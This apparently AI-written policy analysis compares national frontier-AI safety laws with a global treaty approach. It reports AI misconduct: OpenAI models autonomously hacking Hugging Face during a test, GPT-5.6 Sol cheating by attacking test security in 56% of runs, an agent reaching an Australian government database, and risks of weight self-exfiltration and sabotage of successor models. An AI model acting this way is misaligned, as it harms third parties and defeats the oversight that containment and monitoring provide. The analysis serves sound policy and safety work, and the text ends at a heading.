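State laws are becoming more alike. OpenAI has supported frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Lehane hopes they will converge into a national baseline for Congress to adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". The laws have already changed what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework explaining how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has a similar document, and says its original policy helped inspire such requirements.

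So the legal minimum rose in the same period that Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise. These laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk but let them decide much of what it contains, so a company can drop a promise to pause and still comply.

### Europe delays its AI Act

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act through amendments known as the "digital omnibus", which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply by December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, would apply by August 2028, a year later than planned.

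The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and without them companies would not know exactly how to comply. The London policy institute Chatham House says industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and anxiety about growth together moved the EU from safety toward "competitiveness". Both accounts are plausible. Late standards made some delay reasonable, but a government under less economic pressure might have chosen a shorter one. Cost and commercial competition probably both mattered, though we can't tell from the decision how much each contributed.

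The race to superintelligence explains little of the delay to the EU AI Act's rules. Europe has few frontier developers, and the delayed rules cover how people use AI in areas such as hiring. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models that underlie many AI products, began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them. But according to Chatham House, France and Germany had cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on these models during negotiations over the Act.

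### Do developers leave?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will move elsewhere. So far, companies have withheld products from strict markets, but the best-known cases were not about AI safety. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its dispute was mainly over data protection. Apple held back AI features for iPhones in the EU that summer, citing a competition law, and introduced them there the following spring.

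In both cases the company still built the technology. Europeans had to wait for it or do without, but the refusal did not slow the company down or make it more careful. A country that only buys frontier AI can therefore lose access to a product without reducing the danger from its development, while a country where the developers work has more power over them.

A company often can't escape regulation by moving its head office, because a government can regulate whatever the company sells on its territory. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies on this basis. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after California passed its frontier safety law in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that strict rules would not drive them out, because the law mostly requires planning and disclosure, which cost far less than abandoning a large training run. If California ordered a developer to stop such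 a run, the developer would have a much stronger reason to continue it elsewhere.

### Chinese models in American companies

Models cross borders more easily than companies do, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some American companies already use Chinese models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap.

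Those reasons are commercial, and there is no sign that Airbnb was trying to avoid American safety rules, which so far put few limits on what a model can do. Its choice shows how easily an American business can adopt a foreign model, but it isn't evidence that regulation drives companies to do so. Still, if a national standard made American models much more expensive or less useful, customers would already know of foreign substitutes. Lehane expects open models from around the world to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

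A government can still influence which models buyers choose, for example by barring foreign models from government contract work and sensitive infrastructure or by supporting domestic open models as an alternative. A ban could protect particular systems, but it would not affect how carefully a developer in China trains its next model.

### Differences between models

Models built under similar competitive pressure can still behave very differently. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI designed a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to cheat in 56% of runs with its usual safeguards removed, while Astra never tried.

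This result does not show whether competition makes models more likely to cheat. OpenAI made both models and faced much the same rivals throughout, so the gap more likely reflects changes in how it trained them. OpenAI wrote the test itself, after learning from the breach what to look for. Cheating in a test also does not measure the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a national standard banned any model that cheats in more than 10% of runs on such a test without its safeguards. It would block GPT-5.6 Sol but allow Astra, even though Astra is much better at hacking. At least on this measure, OpenAI did not have to build a weaker model to get a better-behaved one.

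## What are the arguments for putting each approach first?

Arguments for national standards mostly concern what one government can do soon, while those for a global mechanism mostly concern dangers that no government can deal with alone. Both may be right, in which case the dispute is over how much time national measures would give governments to coordinate, and whether they would use it.

### The case for national standards first

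OpenAI is a prominent supporter of this order. In September 2026, Lehane listed four priorities for the company: mandatory federal safety rules, state laws until Congress acts, standards that the leading labs adopt among themselves, and compatible standards worldwide. Set out in full, the case for starting at home has five steps:

1. A handful of well-funded laboratories build the most capable systems, and most of them answer to either Washington or Beijing. One legislature can therefore regulate a large share of the danger at its source.
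2. A legislature can act sooner than two rivals can agree, because it needs no concession from the other side.
3. Rules at home can end the domestic race, in which labs undercut each other on safety.
4. A country with no standards has little to offer abroad. It can hardly ask a rival to accept tests that its own companies are free to skip.
5. Any treaty would need national laws behind it, so the work is not wasted.

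Lehane argues that the United States needs credible standards at home "if it is going to lead internationally". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for an international agreement run by the French Center for AI Safety and a nonprofit called The Future Society, still expects national governments to license and audit developers and to punish violations.

The federal rules OpenAI wants are fairly demanding on paper. They include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Lehane says that if a lab can't meet a safety requirement without slowing down, it should slow down. But OpenAI would have to obey these rules and hopes to help write them, so it has an interest in what they contain.

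National authority can also have effects beyond a country's borders. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No foreign government had to agree. As the title suggests, Rasser wants Washington to have a milder option, which is an argument for building up national powers before an emergency. The shutdown did not affect any Chinese models, though.

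The main objection to putting national standards first is that a rival country would continue developing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, puts the American lead at six months to a year.

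Supporters of national standards can answer that most of what they propose would take weeks rather than months. OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 lasted about that long, and the company kept its place at the frontier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that competition was no reason for "rash decisions", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The objection is therefore a good one against a long national pause but weak against testing, auditing and monitoring. How weak depends on whether those measures are enough to make superintelligence safe, which supporters of a global halt deny.

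Critics can also question whether legislatures are faster. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, yet by early December it had passed none of its three frontier AI bills, while Trump and Xi had needed only one summit to agree on a hotline. But a hotline doesn't restrict developers, and a law that does still looks quicker to achieve than a treaty that does. Legislators have to persuade only each other, while a treaty needs the agreement of two governments that distrust each other and then, usually, of their legislatures.

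The claim that good rules at home bring influence abroad is harder to defend. McGuire argues instead that rivals in past arms control accepted limits when they were roughly equal, or when the weaker one concluded that it had lost, as Mikhail Gorbachev did before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. China is behind in AI but still believes it can overtake the United States, so McGuire considers a deal on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" for now. He wants Washington to first convince Beijing that it cannot catch up.

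This also puts national action first, but the aim is to protect the American lead, and a safety rule that delayed American labs by several months would work against it. McGuire does think the two countries will eventually need a negotiated agreement. But if superintelligence arrives while China still believes it can win, his approach will have produced no agreement when one was most needed. It also assumes that both governments will keep treating AI risk as secondary to AI leadership. That fits them fairly well today, but a serious accident could change it quickly.

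### The case for a global mechanism first

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The *Global Call* asks for something narrower, a set of agreed prohibitions. More than 300 prominent people support it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese computer scientists. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also urge quick work on international law. Their shared case is roughly this:

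1. The harm crosses borders, so a country can suffer from a system that it had no power to regulate.
2. A country that restrains itself alone can lose its lead, and with it any influence over how the first superintelligence is built.
3. Verification may become harder each year, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Waiting therefore has a cost.
4. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a national standard that allows developers to build it protects no one.

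The easiest claim to support in the case for putting global mechanisms first is that a country's laws may not reach AI developed abroad. On the day the Security Council met to discuss AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australian law did not govern how OpenAI trained or contained that agent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat which "none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026).

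However, harm that crosses borders does not by itself require a global mechanism. If all the dangerous systems came from one country, that country's law could protect everybody. The argument also depends on the second step, that other developers would carry on. Scher and colleagues go further than most and think even a deal between the United States and China would fail without enforcement elsewhere, because the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

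Bengio is less willing to excuse the companies. He told the Council that they had chosen to race and could slow down, though he added that nobody should count on it. He also asked for licenses and compulsory liability insurance, which national regulators already use for medicines, aviation and nuclear power. He wants international agreements, but his speech does not suggest that countries should wait for them.

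The verification argument is that inspection gets harder the longer governments wait. If the compute needed to train a given system falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only about 40 of the same chips in five years. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips in a data center, but 40 would fit in an ordinary office. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. And once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

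This is a strong argument for beginning work on verification early. It is a weaker argument for putting the whole agreement first, because a government does not need a foreign partner to count its own chips or require its own data centers to report what they are doing. Those records would help inspectors later, but they would cover only one side, and neither government would accept the other's records without verification.

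The two camps disagree most about the last step. A safety floor helps only if someone can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues think nobody can, "including regulators or an international standards body". On that view, it makes little difference whether Washington or the United Nations issues a license to build superintelligence, and the only adequate policy is a global halt.

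Scher and colleagues argue from developers' failures at easier problems, such as reliably stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from cheating on tasks or lying. Inferring that developers would also fail to align superintelligence is reasonable but uncertain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend this inference, and argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A 10% chance would certainly justify great expense, but it would also leave a good chance that alignment is manageable, in which case national standards would still be worth having.

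The *Global Call* doesn't depend on such pessimism. Its examples of possible red lines include bans on AI systems that significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization, and on systems that people could not immediately shut down. A developer who believed its superintelligence would obey a shutdown order could respect both. If MIRI is right about alignment, such bans are too weak, even if every country signs them.

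### Delay, cheating and capture

The simplest objection to putting a global mechanism first is that it would take too long. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They reply that governments should have a text ready for when leaders change their minds, and should meanwhile take less demanding steps that build toward it. The *Global Call* asked for an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But its organizers plan only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers launching them, by that date, so even the optimistic schedule leaves the treaty itself for later.

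The reply shows that preparing a treaty is worthwhile, but preparation doesn't protect anyone before the treaty takes effect. Until then, only national law or the companies' own promises can restrain developers. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years and a treaty in five has a reason to support national rules even if they think those rules are inadequate.

Skeptics also expect cheating. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. Each government could also use its own intelligence services, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on neutral inspectors.

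Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that inspectors would not have to catch everything, because a state that considers a race extremely dangerous will hold back even if it is far from certain that its rival is doing the same. They also expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could check for such a project without learning much about commercial work. That is less plausible now that frontier developers sell the models they train, and the same data centers may serve paying customers one month and train a more capable successor the next. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. If superintelligence is developed through commercial models, their own proposal faces part of the same difficulty.

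Another worry is that a body strong enough to stop superintelligence could also abuse its power. It would monitor training runs and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could use both for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They compare it with the present course, on which perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. Narrow powers shared among several governments look better than that. But the comparison is fair only if superintelligence is coming. If it is many decades away, governments would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

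Large companies might also capture the body. They employ many of the experts it would need, they know the most about their own systems, and their executives are already proposing the standards. Bengio responds that the science must be independent of the companies, and that there must be a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share complete records of what their AI agents did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Outsiders could use those records to check a company's account of an incident.

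National regulators can also be captured by the companies they regulate, possibly more easily, since their governments want domestic companies to succeed. A country without a frontier developer has less reason to protect one, so an international body with many members might be harder to capture. MIRI's design would lose some of that advantage because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, would at first make the decisions jointly.

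### The Manhattan Trap

Some people reject both approaches and say that America should simply win. They often compare the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman reply that anyone with good reasons to join such a race has, for the same reasons, grounds to avoid it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Racing makes sense only if the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which would include the power to neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It also makes sense only if states know this and care above all about survival.
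2. A rival that knows this will see the project as a threat to its existence. It may attack the data centers before the project is finished, or steal the results.
3. A system that can defeat any army is catastrophic if its makers lose control of it. To gain such an advantage before others can respond, its abilities must also grow very fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
4. Even if they keep control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to defend.
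5. Each state should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side benefits from cheating only if the other is likely to cheat too. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state believes with probability p that its rival is holding back. By holding back too, it can expect 10p. By racing, it can expect 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever

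10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9.

Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be good enough, because a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival is holding back too.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. A leader who expects to keep control of superintelligence and benefit from it would value winning more highly. If winning alone is worth w, restraint is better only when p > 1/(11 − w).

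| Value of racing alone (mutual restraint is worth 10) | How likely the rival's restraint must be before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | Restraint never pays |

In the bottom row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would then need punishments as well as inspections, because each side would cheat even if it were sure the other was honest.

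*The Manhattan Trap* has its own example of the difficulty. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%, so a state that cares only about survival will build. An agreement could reverse this only by reducing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. If the United States were 99% confident of control, the agreement would have to reduce that chance below 1%, and it is hard to imagine inspectors providing that much assurance.

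For a confident leader, then, the danger of losing control adds little to the argument, which rests mostly on war and on what happens to democracy. If racing also brings a separate 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk rises to about 24% for the leader who is 90% confident, which is more than the 20% from holding back. For the leader who is 99% confident, it rises to about 16%. That leader would still build, but an agreement would now be safer than building if it brought the Chinese risk below 16%, rather than below 1%.

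American confidence would not make war less likely. A superintelligence that reliably obeys Washington would undermine China's deterrent, so Beijing might find it more alarming than a project that seemed likely to fail. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. A rival would not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence means, did not know how close the project was, or thought it could win the race itself. If McGuire is right that China still hopes to overtake the United States, the third exception may apply now. In that case the race is also close, and neither side has much time for safety. Following McGuire's advice to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up would remove this exception. China might then sign an agreement, as he hopes, or decide that it had to stop the American project by force.

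The threat to democracy is real for the country as a whole but may not deter the people who decide. Officials who would control the superintelligence might see their own increase in power as harmless, or welcome it. The model treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive, so it doesn't account for a government that benefits from something that would harm its citizens.

The argument is convincing to a leader who is unsure of keeping control or takes the risk of war seriously, but not to one who is sure of control, expects no attack and values victory highly. Such a leader may be mistaken about all of this but could still race.

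Where the argument works, it shows that two rivals could both gain from restraint, but it does not settle whether national or global measures should come first. One route to restraint that Katzke and Futerman mention is for one side to commit to holding back if the other does. Congress might make such a commitment by passing limits on superintelligence that take effect once China has adopted equivalent ones. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise is strong enough by itself when survival is at stake, and a legislature can repeal its own laws. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping to its limits.

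### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration objects to heavy constraints, whether national or global. Trump would leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026)), which implies that existing law is enough. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). Months earlier, in June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity". He recommended partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

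A serious argument for this policy is that rules written for dangers nobody has yet seen may turn out to be wrong, and can delay medicines and economic growth that people would certainly value. An international body would also give rivals a say over American companies. If the risk of catastrophe is very low, these drawbacks are hard to justify. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", so the policy makes sense given what he believes.

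It fits less well with his boast of a large lead over China, because such a lead would greatly weaken the main objection to national standards. It also doesn't fit the White House's push for outside safety audits, which would make little sense if the White House saw no danger.

China publicly takes nearly the opposite position. At the Council, it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China's global action plan on AI, published in July 2025, also promotes open-source development and help for poorer countries that want to use AI.

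Of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 mentioned AI, and equitable access was among the main concerns. Most countries have no frontier developer, and many of them now have more to fear from being shut out of the technology than from racing to build it. A treaty that only restricted AI would offer them little, so a government seeking their signatures would probably have to include some form of access.

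However, wider access to models makes it harder to control their use. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them, and inspectors can do little about copies on private computers. Sharing models that are well behind the frontier may be safe enough, but sharing frontier models could give everyone dangerous capabilities at once.

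China's position also requires it to give up little for now. A country that is behind gains from rules that apply equally to the leader, and from a UN framework in which it holds a Security Council veto. The offer may still be sincere. Beijing's willingness to accept inspectors in its own data centers would be a better test of that, but a general call for shared governance does not commit it to accept them. Washington has not tested this either, since it rejects the kind of institution that would send inspectors.

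### Starting with narrow agreements

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a proposal to the Security Council that avoids choosing between the two approaches. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Alongside these, he wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other governments of serious incidents, as Xinhua reports.

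Altman's proposals overlapped with these. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other about vulnerabilities. He also told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. If governments enforced that principle, it would be far stricter than anything else either man proposed, because it might rule out superintelligence for some time.

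Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, are attractive because nobody has to give up much. Hardly any government wants terrorists to use AI to make a plague, and most have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. For the same reason, such a ban would do little to slow the race to superintelligence. Rival countries could comply and still build it as fast as they can.

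Amodei's proposals on verification are more important. If American and Chinese experts learned to test each other's models for one agreed danger, they could use the same methods and working relationships for other dangers. The work would also help a national regulator, which needs tests that developers cannot easily cheat. Verification is therefore one of the few efforts that would be useful whichever approach a government puts first. The risk is that leaders sign the easy part, announce a success and go no further.

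The two executives' recent conduct also gave diplomats a reason to prefer binding rules. ABC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Other governments could not easily have told whether any pacing was happening, though the releases may have been safe and neither company had promised to stop. Amodei told the Council that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company".

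### Doubts about superintelligence as a guide to policy

Some critics think superintelligence is too distant or too poorly defined to guide what governments do now. Delangue came close to this view in his speech to the Council, though he did not say superintelligence was far away. He warned against letting fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He thinks the biggest risk is an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have it but defenders don't, or only a few companies and countries have it. He proposes spreading the technology more widely through open-source tools.

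Autonomous AI agents had attacked his company two months earlier, so he knew the dangers. His argument raises a problem for both strategies. A treaty that reserved frontier AI for two governments, or a licensing law that only the richest labs could satisfy, might reduce the risk of an accident while making the asymmetry worse. But spreading a capability helps defenders only if they can use it at least as well as attackers can. That may be true of finding flaws in software, which a company can then repair. It is much less likely to be true of biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a disease as quickly as software can be fixed.

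Definition is also a problem, because a court would struggle to apply a ban on AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Drafters can mostly get around this by regulating things they can measure. MIRI's proposal limits training compute, and Lehane wants federal rules that depend on what a model can do. But compute limits go out of date, and tests can miss a capability or come too late.

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is a better argument against some policies than others. A decades-long halt would be very expensive if superintelligence were a century away, and so would a race to reach it first. Incident reports, model testing and an inventory of large data centers would still be worth having, because AI agents are already breaking into other people's computers. A government can require a developer to report a break-in without deciding whether the system responsible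 was close to superintelligent.

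## What would national standards need in order to work?

National standards would have to apply to a frontier model from the start of its training, because it can do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Laws already in force mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans. Several bills in Congress would let the US government test models and block dangerous ones, but none has passed.

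A hypothetical example shows where the rules fall short. An American company with billions of dollars in revenue starts training a model called Heron in January 2027. The company hopes Heron will take over much of its AI research and plans to use the model internally for several months before selling access.

### Laws and bills in December 2026

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be much more like California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public.

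No federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its frontier safety provisions come from their Great American AI Act, a much longer draft published in June. Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

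Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. They had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms that Senate aides had described to Reuters.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the model | Can the government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | No |
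| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Yes, on the EU market |
| China's interim measures | In force | The developer, with official review | Yes, for public services |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not passed | Licensed private verifiers | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, with emergency powers |
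| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent verifiers | Yes, release needs approval |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text by mid-September | In dispute | Yes, with appeal to a court |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Heron's developer will therefore probably start training without a federal safety law.

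For now, the US government relies mainly on companies' promises. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors and to set up internal safety monitoring teams by December 31. They are supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

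### Which developers are covered

A regulator needs to know about Heron before it exists. Compute thresholds make that possible, because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it. Heron would exceed both SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

Later models may fall below the compute thresholds in California's and the EU's laws without being less capable. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Both would fall below California's threshold, and the second would barely reach the EU's. After three years, an equally capable model would fall below both thresholds. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic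 risk on other grounds, but California's legislature would have to change the law.

Revenue thresholds leave another gap. SB 53 requires a full safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup could raise billions of dollars to build superintelligence and sell nothing until it succeeded. It would have to report certain incidents but would not need a framework. A threshold based on spending would cover such a company.

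The capability-based rules that Lehane prefers make sense for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but nobody can measure Heron's capabilities until the company has at least partly trained it. A workable law would use compute or spending to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what they must do next. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its duties by developer size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), all frontier developers would publish reports on new models, and large ones would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

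### Protecting the model from theft

If a foreign government steals Heron, it can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. It can also skip much of the work of catching up, so theft reduces the lead that would have given the developer more time to work on safety.

California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and the EU requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk. Neither law specifies which attackers a company must be able to keep out. A company could comply with SB 53 by honestly describing fairly weak security and then doing what it described.

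A better rule would base the required security on what the model can do, and have outside experts test that security by trying to steal the model. It would apply during training, since a half-trained copy of Heron may already be valuable. It would also require safeguards against the model itself, because a system that can hack into computers might copy its own weights to a machine outside the company.

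A strict security requirement could be impossible to meet. RAND judges that companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so a law requiring them to do so would, for now, forbid any model it covered. That might be the right policy for a model that could overpower a government. For less dangerous models, a regulator would have to accept some risk of theft and help companies reduce it, for instance by having intelligence agencies warn them about attacks.

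### Testing before internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking one of OpenAI's own security tests. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. The hack harmed another company without OpenAI putting a new product on the market.

A law requiring safety tests only before release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in, and one requiring them before internal use would not have prevented it either, because it happened during a test. Regulators therefore also need containment rules, which require measures to stop a model from acting outside its test environment. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER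 Act*.

For Heron, containment could mean using a copy of the internet instead of the real one, giving the model no working passwords, and running a monitor that can cut it off within seconds. Before the test, someone who didn't design it should try to break out of the test environment. These precautions make tests less realistic, so the model may behave differently than it would on a real network, but hacking tests on a live network put strangers at risk without their consent.

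Once Heron passes its first tests, the company will want its researchers to use it. This internal use may be more dangerous than the public release. A model that writes training code and runs experiments could plant a flaw in its successor, and a company racing its rivals has a strong incentive to give the model more freedom.

SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks it creates and send summaries to California's emergency services office, normally every three months. Heron could do three months of research before the state heard about it, and even then the state could not stop it. The EU's duties are mainly for models that a company places on the European market, so they apply less strongly to a model kept for internal research. China's interim measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use.

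The SAFE AI Act goes further than any of these because, according to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. OpenAI has voluntarily begun requiring a similar alignment evaluation before a model's wider internal use, and it monitors each full run, including the reasoning the model writes out before acting. This shows that the requirement is practical, but a company that sets its own test can lower the pass mark when it falls behind competitors.

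A law would still have to define "wide" internal use. The number of employees using a model is a poor measure, since one researcher could run ten thousand copies of Heron. A better test would be whether the model is allowed to run experiments, change the company's code or reach outside systems without a person approving each step.

### Who runs the tests

Independent evaluators need more access than a customer has. They need Heron's written reasoning, information about its training, versions of it without the usual safeguards, and enough time and compute to try to make it misbehave. Without these, they may learn only how well the company has trained Heron to refuse obvious requests.

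The American bills differ on who these evaluators should be. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations, while SAFE would put government staff inside the companies. In the Senate talks, Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

Private verifiers can hire quickly and pay better than a government. But if developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. The July FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this by ordering a new under secretary of commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill created that official's post in one line of its definitions but assigned it a long list of regulations to write. A regulator could instead assign verifiers to companies and pay the verifiers from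 a common fee, so Heron's developer could not choose its own verifier.

Government evaluators have fewer commercial conflicts of interest, but they work for politicians. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asked agencies other than the American testing body to develop classified cybersecurity tests and a voluntary framework. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave the testing body no role. Officials also told the body to stop publishing its reviews of models (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Its director left in July after three months in the job, just as the White House was giving the body's work more importance, according to CyberScoop.

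The body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The government uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI in general. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. Closer ties could help it act quickly on a dangerous model, but they could also let officials suppress a bad result about a favored company or seek one about a company they dislike.

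Funding is also a problem. The American body started in 2024 with about $10 million. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the American body (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

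Testing the models companies use internally could require many more evaluators than testing only the models they release. As a rough estimate, suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and testing each model takes ten evaluators one month. That is 200 person-months a year, or about 17 full-time evaluators. If each company also uses ten internal versions for every model it releases, testing those as thoroughly would take about 167 more evaluators. AI tools could do part of the work, but someone has to check the tools, especially if they were made by the developer whose models are being tested.

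### When a model recognizes a test

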